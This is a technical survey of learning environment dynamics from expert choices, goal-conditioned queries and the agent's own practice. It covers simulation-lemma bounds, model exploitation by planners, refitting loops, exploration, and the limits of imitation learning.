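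An expert can inform a learner in several ways. A recording shows the outcome of an action the expert took. The expert's choice of that action is also evidence of how it compares with the actions the expert passed over, but the learner can use this evidence only if it knows the expert's goal and trusts the expert to know how to achieve it. The learner can also ask the expert questions, possibly about goals the expert has never pursued. An expert that corrects the learner during practice provides a mixture of these kinds of information, because the learner's own mistakes help determine which states come up.

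### Inverse Transition Learning

In *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning*, Benac, Sharma and colleagues (2026) use this reasoning about choices to estimate a table of transition probabilities. They assume that the learner knows the reward for each state and action, and that the expert is nearly optimal.

Their definition of "nearly optimal" uses the value Q(s, a), which is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. The expert takes only actions whose value is within ε of the best one, and it takes each of those at least sometimes. Benac and colleagues also assume a gap: every action outside this group is worse than every action inside it by at least ε. The expert's record in a state then sorts the actions into valid ones, which it took, and invalid ones, which it did not. Any candidate model has to satisfy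 two constraints:

Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′) ≥ ε, for every valid a and invalid a′

|Q(s, a) − Q(s, a″)| ≤ ε, for every two valid actions a and a″

These restrict the transition probabilities because Q depends on them. Write R(s, a) for the immediate reward, V(s') for the value of the next state and γ for the discount on later rewards. The first constraint becomes

R(s, a) − R(s, a′) + γ Σ [T(s' | s, a) − T(s' | s, a′)] V(s') ≥ ε

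where the sum runs over next states s'. For a single attempt at the door, with an open door worth 1, a closed door worth 0 and no discount, this is 0.9 − p ≥ ε. If ε is 0.1, pulling works at most 80% of the time.

The constraint is less specific when an action has more than two possible outcomes. If pulling can open the door, leave it shut or tear off the handle, the constraint limits the expected value of pulling but does not determine the probability of each outcome.

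Many models usually satisfy the constraints, so Benac and colleagues choose one that stays close to the counting estimate, giving more weight to transitions with more data. The values V depend on the unknown probabilities, so their method holds V fixed, solves the resulting problem, recomputes V and repeats until the constraints hold.

The Bayesian version keeps a distribution over models. It starts from a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes. It then updates this distribution with the counts and excludes every model that breaks a constraint. An earlier version, *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning for Offline Settings* (Benac, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2023), drew models at random and discarded those that broke a constraint, which in larger problems is nearly all of them. The 2026 version uses a sampler that moves through the space of models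 and bounces off the boundary of the forbidden region, so it rejects only 20% to 60% of draws.

### Simulated worlds and intensive-care records

Benac and colleagues tested the method on a grid of 25 states with a goal in one corner, and on ten random worlds with 15 states and five actions each. The simulated expert's data covered only some of the states. For each method, they planned in the learned model and measured how often the planned action was truly near-optimal. They then changed the reward and planned again with the same model. One rival method, maximum causal entropy, assumes the expert takes better actions exponentially more often.

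| Method | Grid, same reward | Grid, new reward | Random worlds, same reward | Random worlds, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Maximum causal entropy | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Inverse Transition Learning | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Bayesian version | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.38 |

The expert's choices helped a great deal when the goal stayed the same. In the random worlds, the new reward reversed the ranking of the states, and most of the benefit disappeared. The Bayesian version did worse than counting. This is expected, because choices made for one goal rank the actions for that goal.

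Inverse Transition Learning estimated the transition probabilities only slightly more accurately than counting did. The total distance of its estimates from the true transition table was 137 in the grid, compared with 141 for counting, and 102 in the random worlds, compared with 111. The method was much better at learning which actions the expert would favour than at learning what those actions do. It took under a second per dataset, while the Bayesian version took about four hours for the grid.

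The medical test used MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records. Benac and colleagues selected 1,684 intensive-care stays by patients with low blood pressure, which gave about 100,000 transitions. They sorted the patients' conditions into 36 states, with four possible treatments: none, drugs that raise blood pressure, intravenous fluids, or both. The reward fell as oxygen, blood pressure or kidney function worsened. A treatment counted as valid in a state if clinicians had used it there at least 5% of the time.

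Plans from Inverse Transition Learning chose a valid treatment in 100% of states, compared with 52% for counting. Nobody knows the true transition probabilities for these patients, so the plans were judged against the clinicians' own behaviour, which the method's constraints impose. The 100% therefore shows that the method enforced its constraints, but it is little evidence that patients would do better. The plans also matched the single preferred treatment in 51% of states, compared with 33% for counting. This is somewhat better evidence, because the constraints only partly determine the result.

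In one state, clinicians had never given fluids alone. For that treatment, counting assigned equal probability to every next state, and maximum causal entropy put all the probability on one. Inverse Transition Learning gave a nearly uniform distribution, with some outcomes slightly more likely than others. That seems about right, because the only evidence in the data about the treatment in that state is that clinicians chose not to use it.

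### When the expert is wrong or wants something else

The constraints are absolute, so they can override data. Suppose a clumsy expert pushes the door 190 times, opening it 171 times, and pulls it 10 times by mistake, never opening it. Under the 5% rule both actions are valid, so their values must lie within ε of each other. With ε = 0.1, the closest model that satisfies the constraint predicts that pushing works 86% of the time and pulling 76%, even though pulling always failed. A looser ε or a stricter rule for valid actions would avoid this, but the learner would need to know that the expert is clumsy.

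An expert can also be consistent but mistaken. If someone once told it that the door never opens when pulled, it will always push, even if pulling would work every time. Its choices then reveal its beliefs about the door. Some earlier methods, which the 2023 paper cites, aimed to recover an expert's beliefs about the dynamics, which may be false.

Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an expert that recommends the path to a carrot over the path to a treasure. The expert may prefer carrots, or it may prefer the treasure and know that the path there is very hard. A learner that wrongly assumes the expert prefers carrots will see no reason to think the treasure path is difficult.

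Benac and colleagues also tried learning the reward and the transitions together. In the grid this worked almost as well as knowing the reward, but the learner's prior already placed the reward at the goal, so it only had to infer the smaller penalties.

### Asking about goals of the learner's choosing

A learner that can set the expert's goal avoids this ambiguity, provided the expert pursues that goal. It can also ask about actions the expert would never take for its own purposes. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that the answers to enough such questions determine the transition probabilities.

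The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour could arise without an internal model, because the world is its own best model. Richens and colleagues argue instead that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned an internal model.

The theorem concerns a *goal-conditioned agent*, a policy that takes a goal as input along with the history so far. A simple goal is to reach a certain state, or take a certain action in it, either now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can be put in sequence, and the number of sub-goals in the sequence is its depth, n. Two goals can also be joined by "or", so that achieving either is enough. An agent has failure rate δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

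Suppose the learner wants to know the probability that pulling opens the door, which the expert knows is 0.3. The learner gives the expert a goal that it can meet in two ways. It can beep, then pull the door ten times with at most k openings, or it can nod, then pull the door ten times with more than k openings. The expert shuts the door after each opening. It cannot influence whether a pull works, so its only real decision is which of the two to attempt, and its first move reveals that choice.

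| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Expert's first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | Nod |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Nod |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Nod |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Beep |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Beep |

The expert switches at k = 3, the median number of openings in ten pulls, so the learner estimates the probability of an opening as 3/10. An optimal expert would switch there only if the probability were between about 0.26 and 0.36. The learner can stop the expert after its first move, so it can infer the effect of pulling even though the expert never pulls.

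An imperfect expert may switch in the wrong place, but any expert with a failure rate below 0.38 still switches at exactly k = 3. Beeping at k = 2 would mean accepting a 0.38 chance of success when 0.62 was available, which requires a failure rate of at least 0.38. Nodding at k = 3 would require a failure rate of at least 0.46.

Richens and colleagues turn this argument into a bound on the difference between the estimate P̂ and the true probability P:

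|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0, the bound is √0.005, or about 0.07. Depth 101 corresponds to 50 pulls, because each pull adds two sub-goals, one for returning to the door and pulling and one for the result, and the signal adds one more. The bound equals the standard error the learner would have after pulling the door 50 times itself. If the expert succeeds two-thirds as often as an ideal one would (δ = 1/3), the bound rises only to about 0.09. For any δ below 1, greater depth can make the bound as small as desired.

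Rare events are harder to infer. If pulling opens the door 1% of the time, the error bound at depth 101 is 0.014, which is larger than the probability itself. An agent can therefore meet the standard while knowing almost nothing about unlikely outcomes.

### Testing the method, and a case where it fails

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random world of 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each amount. For the agents with the most training, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.034 at depth 50, and levelled off at 0.031. For those with 500 steps, it fell from 0.171 to 0.155. The error that remained at great depth probably came from gaps in what the agents had learned, since deeper questions did not remove it.

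Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee about them. The procedure still worked, because the agents did well on average. But each agent had learned an explicit transition table and planned with it. The test therefore shows that the procedure can recover an existing model from an agent's actions alone, but not that an agent trained without an explicit model acquires one.

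Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of an agent that is optimal only for immediate outcomes reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. If every action has the same effect in any given state, every choice is optimal for every one-step goal, whatever the shared probabilities are. Any set of choices therefore fits a world where pulling, like every other action, opens the door never, always or half the time.

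This also explains how the expert's choice to push could give a limit of 0.9 for pulling. The choice supplied only the comparison between pushing and pulling, and the 0.9 came from the recordings of pushing. With deeper goals, the learner can compare pulling with itself over repeated attempts, and the number of attempts provides a scale.

### Certifying single transitions

An agent that handles every goal up to a large depth almost equally well is hard to find. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a deterministic agent that reacts only to the current state and the goal cannot be uniformly competent at all depths unless it is optimal. Suppose such an agent achieves 90% of the best possible success rate on some goal. If it must achieve that goal seven times in a row, returning to the start each time, its relative success rate falls to 0.9⁷, or 48%, and more repetitions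 bring it as close to zero as desired. Richens and colleagues fix a maximum depth, so this proof does not contradict their result.

Lu and colleagues therefore ask only whether an agent is competent on goals about one transition. Their questions offer a choice between *exactly* r openings in n pulls and *exactly* r + 1. For an optimal agent, the two are equally likely when

P = (r + 1)/(n + 1)

so the place where its preference switches pins P down to an interval of width 1/(n + 1). The learner takes the midpoint as its estimate. With failure rate δ below 0.5, the bound is

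|P̂ − P| ≤ 1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P)/(1 − 2δ)

For P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0, the new bound is about 0.005, compared with 0.07 from the earlier formula. This comparison overstates the new bound's advantage, because n in its proof counts pulls, not sub-goals. At a true goal depth of 101, which allows 50 pulls, the new bound is about 0.01, still seven times tighter than the earlier one.

The new bound's advantage depends on a low failure rate. With δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5, the new bound never falls below 0.03, however many pulls the question involves, while the bound of Richens and colleagues keeps shrinking and drops below 0.01 at a depth of about 5,600.

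The certificate also requires the true transition probability, which a learner usually doesn't know. The algorithm takes this probability along with the agent's policy, the transition, the number of pulls and a failure rate. It uses the agent's answers to compute an interval and issues a certificate only if the true probability lies inside it. The estimate doesn't require the true probability, so a learner that has never pulled the door can ask the questions and compute an estimate, but cannot certify it.

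Lu and colleagues suggest that a simulator, logged data or targeted measurement could supply the true value, or a good estimate of it. Their method then serves as an audit that finds the transitions on which an agent's behaviour agrees with known facts. In a world of 20 states and 5 actions, with 100 pulls per question, 7% of the tested transitions were certified at δ = 0.01 and 29% at δ = 0.1. Certified transitions had much smaller errors than the others, largely because the test itself compares the answers with the truth. In a maze of 625 states, agents reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both were at certified transitions, but often got stuck in loops when they were at uncertified ones.

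A learner that doesn't know the true value of P can still detect some incompetent experts. If an expert's answers imply that P is both above 0.6 and below 0.4, the expert cannot be as competent as assumed. However, consistent answers don't prove competence. Lu and colleagues show that when an agent performs badly, there is another world in which the same behaviour would count as good.

### What the answers depend on

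Both theorems assume a finite world whose transition probabilities never change and in which every state can be reached from every other. The last assumption fails if a robot might tear off the door handle, because it could not then return to a state where the handle is attached. The theorems also assume that the agent sees the whole state. If whether the door opens depends on a hidden bolt, successive pulls are not independent, and the expert's switching point no longer has a simple interpretation. Richens and colleagues leave open what an agent would have to learn about hidden parts of the world.

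The policy must also be deterministic, because a person who sometimes nods and sometimes beeps in reply to the same question does not have a single switching point. Lu and colleagues propose using the likelihood of each answer to extend their test to agents that choose partly at random.

In practice, the most important assumption is that the expert honestly pursues the stated goal. The learner sees only the first move, so an expert that nods out of habit, misunderstands the question or wants to mislead will produce a switching point unrelated to the door. The learner could check by letting the expert carry out the whole goal many times and measuring its success rate. But each run at depth 101 includes 50 pulls, and counting outcomes over a few runs would be enough to estimate the probability. Asking therefore saves effort only when the learner has some other reason to trust the expert.

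Richens and colleagues consider an expert that acts almost optimally according to a model that may be false. Asking it the same questions recovers that model with the same error bound, even if the model is false. The answers reveal what the expert believes, so their usefulness to a learner depends on how the expert formed those beliefs.

### Determining a model and computing with one

The theorem of Richens and colleagues concerns what an observer can work out from a policy and does not establish what happens inside the agent. Suppose someone gives a machine a list of replies for the ten-pull question: nod for k = 0, 1 and 2, and beep from 3 upwards. An observer could work out from the list that pulling works about 30% of the time, but the machine calculates no probabilities and predicts nothing. An observer could work out the whole transition table in the same way from a list covering every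 goal.

Such a list would be impossibly long for any interesting world, so a compact agent that handles many new goals is likely to be doing something more like prediction. This argument from the agent's limited size is plausible, but it isn't part of the theorem. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The transition table also doesn't always determine what causes what within a single time step, which an agent may need to know when its environment changes and not just its goal.

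An agent may also have an accurate model but plan badly with it, so its choices give a poor estimate of what it knows. Researchers who can inspect a neural network may find information in its internal activations that questions about goals would not reveal.

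## Learning from the agent's own actions

An expert's choices and answers are good evidence about what pulling a door does only if the expert knows how the door behaves and is pursuing the goal the learner assumes. A robot that pulls the door itself can learn from the result without either condition. It also has reason to practise because planning leads it into states the expert never visited.

Suppose the recordings show the expert walking up to the handle side of the door and pushing there. The robot's planner looks only for actions with a good predicted outcome, so it may choose to push near the hinges, which saves a few steps. A push there barely moves a real door, and the robot ends up wedged against the frame. No recording contains that state, so every prediction from there on is a guess.

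### From prediction errors to planning errors

The *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, limits how much a model's prediction errors can make the total reward a policy would collect in the model differ from the total it would collect in reality. Suppose each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ. The largest possible total is then 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. Researchers call this number the *effective horizon* because it is roughly how many steps ahead rewards still matter.

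The lemma measures the model's error by *total variation distance*, the share of probability that would have to move to turn the predicted distribution into the true one. If pushing opens the door 90% of the time and the model predicts 89%, the distance is 0.01. The lemma assumes that this distance is at most ε for every state and action.

Now fix a policy. Write a for its action in state s, T̂ for the model's transition distribution, V for the policy's total reward in reality and V̂ for its total in the model. Each total is the immediate reward plus the discounted total from the next state:

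V(s) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s' | s, a) V(s')

V̂(s) = R(s, a) + γ Σ T̂(s' | s, a) V̂(s')

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ T(s' | s, a) [V(s') − V̂(s')] + γ Σ [T(s' | s, a) − T̂(s' | s, a)] V̂(s')

Let D be the largest gap between V and V̂ in any state. The first sum is an average of such gaps, so the first term is at most γD. In the second sum the model has put at most ε of the probability in the wrong place, and moving it can change the total by at most ε/(1 − γ). Therefore

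D ≤ γD + γε/(1 − γ), which gives D ≤ γε/(1 − γ)²

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that this overstates the damage. The derivation lets the model misplace a fresh ε at every step, and over a long horizon that adds up to more probability than there is. They track the probability that the model and reality still share. Each step preserves at least a fraction 1 − ε of it, so at least (1 − ε)ᵗ remains after t steps, and the bound becomes 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε)). For ε = 0.01:

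| Discount γ | Largest possible total | Classical bound on the error | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |

The new bound cannot be improved. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step for holding open a door that would otherwise swing shut. The robot never loses its grip, but the model predicts a 1% chance at each step that it will permanently lose its grip. With γ = 0.99, the true total is 100 and the model's total is 50.3, so a 1% error at each step makes the model underestimate the total reward by about half.

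The policy a planner picks can fall short of the best policy's value by up to twice the bound, because the model's estimate may be too high for the chosen policy and too low for the best one. At γ = 0.99, that gap is almost the full range of possible values.

All of this assumes that the error is at most ε everywhere, which expert recordings can't provide. *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2005) uses a version of the lemma that drops this assumption. For a task of H steps with rewards of at most 1, if the error is at most ε on some set of state-action pairs and the policy leaves that set with probability η, the value error is at most H²ε + Hη. Suppose H = 10 and ε = 0.001. With the same model, the bound is 0.2 for an expert who leaves the set with probability 0.01 and 5.1 for a planner's policy that leaves it with probability 0.5, on a scale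 of about 10.

Other versions average the error over the state-action pairs the policy visits, either in the model, as in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023), or in the real environment, as in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026). In every version, the relevant error is on the planner's own path, and held-out expert recordings don't measure that error.

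### Why errors compound and why planners find them

With an error of 1% per step, the model and reality are guaranteed to share 90% of their probability after 10 steps of a rollout and 37% after 100. Real rollouts can do worse because the first mistake moves the predicted state slightly away from the recorded states, to where the model is less accurate, so the next mistake tends to be larger. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes this process in planners that improve a plan by following the slope of its predicted cost. Nothing in this method favors actions that resemble the expert's, so the planner soon pushes the model into parts of the latent space that training rarely or never reached.

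A planner also tends to choose plans whose success rates the model overestimates. Suppose it compares 300 plans that each open the door half the time, and the model's predicted success rates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The predictions average 0.5, but the planner picks the plan with the highest one, which will typically be close to 0.8. That plan still works only half the time, and the gap between predicted and actual success grows as the planner compares more plans.

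Ha and Schmidhuber encountered this problem in 2018 when they trained a controller entirely inside a learned model of a shooting game. The controller found a way to move that stopped the simulated monsters from firing, but it did not work in the real game. They reduced the problem by making the model's predictions more random, which made such tricks unreliable. In *When to Trust Your Model* (2019), Janner, Fu and colleagues gave errors little time to grow by using short rollouts that started from states the agent had visited in the real environment. According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), the term *model exploitation* became standard after these two papers.

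Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured the effect by carrying out the planner's current plan after every round of its search. They used released world models and the same type of search as LeWorldModel. In a task where an agent has to get through a door in a wall, the success rate with the model DINO-WM peaked at 0.56 after 11 rounds, then fell to 0.39 after 30 rounds and 0.28 after 60, even though the predicted cost kept falling. After 30 rounds, the plan failed on 52% of the problems that a plan from an earlier round had solved.

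In seven of thirteen combinations of model, task and search method, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems solved at some point during the search. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%. Exploitation is therefore common but far from universal, and running the test on about 50 problems shows whether a particular planner is affected.

On the task with the wall, the model's predicted cost was barely better than guessing at separating failing plans from working ones, with a score of 0.51 where 0.5 is guessing. Restricting actions to the range seen in training cut the failure figure on that task from 52% to 37%. The restriction did not help with a robot arm moving a cube, where the harmful plans combined ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicted.

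As a remedy, Tian and colleagues propose a "round-trip check". It uses an inverse model, the kind that fills in missing action labels, to infer the action between each pair of consecutive predicted states, and penalizes the plan if that action differs from the planned one. Because these world models predict one state for every five actions, and many sets of five lead to the same place, the check compares only the sum of the five. It raised DINO-WM's success rate from 0.39 to 0.76 without retraining, and added at most 3.1% to planning time on any model tested. The original problem arose partly because some position labels in the training data disagreed with the images. A model retrained on corrected labels reached 0.82, so the check achieved most of the improvement that correcting the labels did.

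No check can completely remove the problem. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a model exploitable if it predicts a higher value for one policy than for another when their real values are in the opposite order. The paper proves that if a set of policies includes all the small variations around some policy, every model is exploitable on that set unless it ranks all the policies correctly or rates them all the same. The proof considers small changes to a policy. If some change raises the predicted value and lowers the real one, the model misranks the policies before and after the change. If no such change exists anywhere, the model must either rank all the policies correctly or rate them all the same.

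Many of these misrankings are negligible, so the paper also calculates how far ahead a planner can look before serious ones become possible. Suppose we want to rule out any pair of policies where one is better by more than 1 unit of reward in the model but worse by more than 1 in reality. The longest safe effective horizon is then 1 + 1/√ε. With ε = 0.01, this is 11 steps. Extending it to 100 steps requires an error of about 0.0001, a hundred times smaller. The formula supports using short rollouts, because planning far ahead by improving the model alone requires a much more accurate model.

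### Practising and refitting

Abbeel and Ng proposed correcting the model with data from the learner's own attempts at the task. A teacher first demonstrates the task, and the learner fits a model to the recordings, finds the best policy in that model and runs it for real. If the policy does about as well as the teacher, the learner stops. Otherwise it adds the failed run to its data and repeats the process from the fitting step. Each run uses the policy that the learner currently expects to work best, so there is no separate exploration.

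Their proof that this works has two parts. First, enough demonstrations make the model accurate for the teacher's policy, and it stays accurate as other data are added. Second, the learner picks a different policy only if the model predicts it will do at least as well as the teacher's. If the new policy then does clearly worse in reality, the prediction was too high, and by the simulation lemma the policy must have visited state-action pairs where the model is wrong. The failed run supplies data on those pairs, so this can happen only a limited number of times before the model has no serious errors left.

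The theorem guarantees that, with high probability, the final policy is within a chosen margin α of the teacher's after a number of rounds that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The constants are enormous. For 10 states, 2 actions, 10-step episodes and a margin of 1 point in about 10, the formula in the proof gives more than 800 billion demonstrations, before a further logarithmic factor. Far fewer should be enough in practice, so the theorem is better read as an explanation of why the loop eventually stops.

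The proof also assumes that the true dynamics belong to the family of models the learner can fit. A table always satisfies this if it has the right states, but a simple formula for a helicopter or a sticky door doesn't. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, removed the assumption. Their loop runs as follows:

1. Start with an initial model and plan with it to get a first policy.
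2. Collect a batch of new transitions in the real system, half of them from an exploration source, such as the expert acting with a little random noise, and half from running the current policy.
3. Add the batch to all the earlier data and refit the model to everything.
4. Plan with the new model to get the next policy.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a fixed number of rounds, then keep the policy that performed best.

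To see what the loop adds, compare it with fitting the model once to data from the exploration source. Let c(π) be the mismatch between a policy and that source, meaning the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often π visits the pair to how often the source produces it. Let π̂ be the learned policy and π′ any policy we want to compare it with. With costs between 0 and 1 in place of rewards, and apart from errors in the planning itself, the guarantees are:

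One batch: extra cost of π̂ ≤ [c(π̂) + c(π′)] × γε/(1 − γ)²

The loop: extra cost of π̂ ≤ 2c(π′) × γε/(1 − γ)²

In both lines, ε is the average total variation error on the training data. The first line comes from applying the simulation lemma twice, once for each policy, and scaling each error up by that policy's mismatch.

When the model is trained on a single batch, the term c(π̂) can make the guarantee useless. Suppose the model is completely wrong about pulling but otherwise correct, and pulls make up 1 in 1,000 training steps. Its average error on the data is only 0.001. If the learned policy then pulls on one step in ten, the mismatch is 100 and the average error rises to 0.1. If the data contain no pulls, the mismatch is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. The learner can't prevent this by choosing the right data at the start, because π̂ depends on the fitted model. Planning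 makes the problem worse because it favors regions where the model underestimates the cost, and those regions often have little data.

In the loop, half of each batch comes from the current model's policy, so any model error that the policy encounters shows up in the training error and has to be dealt with in refitting. The remaining mismatch, c(π′), is unavoidable because no learner can be guaranteed to match a policy that visits situations the data doesn't cover.

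The loop needs a refitting method whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight, a property called *no-regret*. Counting has this property with high probability. With such a method, the loop produces either a good policy or proof that no model in the family fits the collected data well, in which case the designer needs a richer family. Fitting a model to a single batch can give a low training error and a bad policy, with no sign of which part failed.

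Ross and Bagnell tested the loop on a simulated helicopter with 21 state variables and 4 controls. In one version of the hovering task, the controls took effect one step late, which the model could not represent. The loop learned to hover with each of three exploration sources. Training on a single batch did well with only one source in each version. The loop eventually outperformed the expert controller that supplied data, while Abbeel and Ng's method improved at first and then levelled off. Their method uses the expert only at the start, so the learner's own runs gradually outnumber the demonstrations, and an imperfect model loses accuracy in the good region as it fits the rest. The even split in step 2 prevents this.

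Some current methods train neural models with versions of this loop. "Online World Modeling", from *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, corrects the trajectories that its planner proposes and trains the model further on them. *SAFER* (2026), a system for autonomous driving, refits its model on the states that its planner reaches.

### Exploring on purpose

Running the agent's current best policy corrects overestimates much more reliably than underestimates. Suppose pushing a door works 90% of the time and the model predicts 95% for pulling. The planner pulls, the door stays shut more often than predicted, and the model improves. Now suppose pulling always works but the model predicts 50%. The planner never pulls, so it collects no data that would change the prediction. This is acceptable for Abbeel and Ng, whose goal is only to match the teacher. Ross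 and Bagnell's guarantee has the same gap, since it doesn't cover performance relative to policies that pull if the exploration source never does.

One solution is to be optimistic about anything untried. R-Max, an algorithm that Brafman and Tennenholtz published in 2002, treats every state-action pair that the agent has tried too few times as if it led to the highest possible reward. The agent therefore seeks out those pairs, and either they turn out to be good or the data it collects replace the optimistic assumption. The bonus that Sutton's Dyna gave to actions not tried for a long time had a similar purpose.

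Neural models don't keep counts, so researchers estimate uncertainty in other ways. They often train several models from different starting weights and reward the planner for reaching states where the models disagree. Suppose five models put the chance that pulling opens the door at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, while all five put pushing between 0.89 and 0.91. The standard deviation is 0.28 for pulling and under 0.01 for pushing, so the planner will pull. As pulls accumulate, the models' predictions converge and the reward fades. The reward fades even if the door opens on only half of all pulls, because all five predictions settle near 0.5. A reward for surprising outcomes would never fade at such a door, since each outcome remains unpredictable. Disagreement can miss errors, however, because five similar networks trained on the same data may all make the same wrong prediction.

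*SAFER* cites two examples from 2020 of using uncertainty this way. Sekar and colleagues' agent plans towards states it expects to find novel, and Curi and colleagues' agent acts on the most optimistic outcomes that are possible under its model. Some newer systems send the agent where they predict the model will hallucinate.

Uncertainty estimates can also keep an agent away from transitions it knows little about. MOReL, which Kidambi and colleagues introduced in 2020 for learning from a fixed dataset, changes the model so that highly uncertain transitions lead to a state the agent can't leave. This makes sense when the agent can't collect more data, but an agent that is still practising needs an incentive to try those transitions.

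An agent can deliberately explore a single door by pulling it repeatedly. Twenty pulls give an estimate of the probability that the door opens, with a standard error of at most √(0.25/20), or about 0.11, whatever the true probability.

The robot can also choose each trial by how much it is likely to learn from it. Suppose it has made 200 pushes and no pulls, starting from a prior that treats every probability as equally likely. One more push would reduce the standard deviation for pushing, already 0.02, by less than 0.0001. One pull would reduce the standard deviation for pulling from 0.29 to 0.24, whichever way it turns out, so the robot should try a pull first.

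The robot can also use its results to decide when to stop experimenting. If pulling worked as well as pushing, three pulls in a row would fail only once in 1,000 times, so after three failures a robot that only wants the better action can stop. If 19 of 20 pulls succeed, the robot still can't tell whether pulling is better than pushing. Finding out would take hundreds more trials of both, which may not be worth the effort for a difference of about 5 percentage points. An agent that has to work out the rules of an unfamiliar game also has to choose between experiments, but with far more possible explanations to consider.

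An agent can also explore before it has a task. In *reward-free exploration*, it first gathers data about the dynamics alone, then receives a reward function and plans with what it has learned. Jin and colleagues proved in 2020 that on the order of H⁵|S|²|A|/ε² episodes are enough to learn, with high probability, a model that supports near-optimal plans for every reward function at once. Here H is the number of steps in an episode, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and ε is the acceptable loss of reward.

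### What knowing the dynamics is worth

A learner could skip the model and copy the expert's action in each state. But if it goes wrong with probability 0.1% at each step and never recovers, it loses about 4.9 points out of 100 in a 100-step task. The loss grows roughly with the square of the task's length, because in a longer task the learner has more chances to go wrong and more to lose when it does.

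Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, proved that without knowledge of the dynamics no method can avoid this in the worst case. Given N expert episodes, every learner has some problem on which it falls short of the expert by an amount of order

|S|H²/N

Copying a deterministic expert achieves this order, so it is optimal in this sense. The limit holds even if the learner can act in the world for N episodes and ask the expert what to do in every state it visits. In a state it has never visited, the learner doesn't know what the expert would do or where any action leads, so it has to act arbitrarily and may never return to a state it knows.

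If the learner knows the dynamics and the expert is deterministic, the MIMIC-MD algorithm performs worse than the expert by at most order |S|H^{3/2}/N. It copies the expert in states that the recordings cover. In other states, it chooses actions that bring its overall distribution of visited states close to the expert's. Because the learner knows the dynamics, it can calculate how often the expert would follow any path through covered states. It needs the recordings only to estimate how often the expert follows other paths, so it estimates the expert's state distribution more accurately.

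For |S| = 100, H = 100 and N = 100,000, ignoring constants, the shortfall is 10 points out of 100 when the learner doesn't know the dynamics and 1 point when it does. The improvement is a factor of √H, so it grows with the length of the task. Rajaraman and colleagues also show that even a learner with perfect knowledge of the dynamics can't reduce the shortfall below order |S|H/N.

An agent can learn the missing dynamics through practice. Xu, Li and Yu (2021), in *More Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning Algorithms with Known and Unknown Transitions*, combine reward-free exploration with a method related to MIMIC-MD. Their approach needs on the order of H^{3/2}|S|/ε expert episodes, as if the dynamics were known, but also on the order of H³|S|²|A|/ε² practice episodes. This is consistent with the limit for learners that may query the expert, because those learners get only N episodes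 of interaction. With 100 states, 5 actions, 100 steps and an acceptable loss of 1 point, the formulas reduce the expert episodes from a million to 100,000 but add 50 billion practice episodes. These are worst-case figures without constants, but they suggest that the method is worthwhile only where practice episodes are very easy to generate, as in a simulator.

### Many tasks, one set of dynamics

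A model of a door helps an agent go through it, close it quietly or prop it open, whereas recordings of someone going through it mainly teach the agent to do that. *World Action Planner* (Zhang, Huang and Du, 2026) turns this intuition into a theorem. It considers |C| tasks that share states, actions and dynamics but have different rewards. One learner imitates an expert from K episodes divided among the tasks. The other explores for K episodes and then plans in the model it has learned, using each task's known reward function.

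The planner's loss on every task shrinks like √(H⁵|S|²|A|/K), regardless of the number of tasks. For any imitator, there is a set of tasks on which the average loss is at least of order H|S||C|/K, capped at order H. The planner can use every explored transition for all tasks, but an imitator can use an expert's action only to learn about the task the expert was doing.

The imitator's loss falls faster as K grows, so it does better when there are few tasks. Planning has the better guarantee only when the number of tasks, |C|, exceeds roughly H⁴|S||A|/ε. For 100 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and an acceptable loss of 1 point, that is about 5 million tasks. Planning could become better with far fewer tasks, since the planner's guarantee is an upper limit that a better algorithm or proof might lower.

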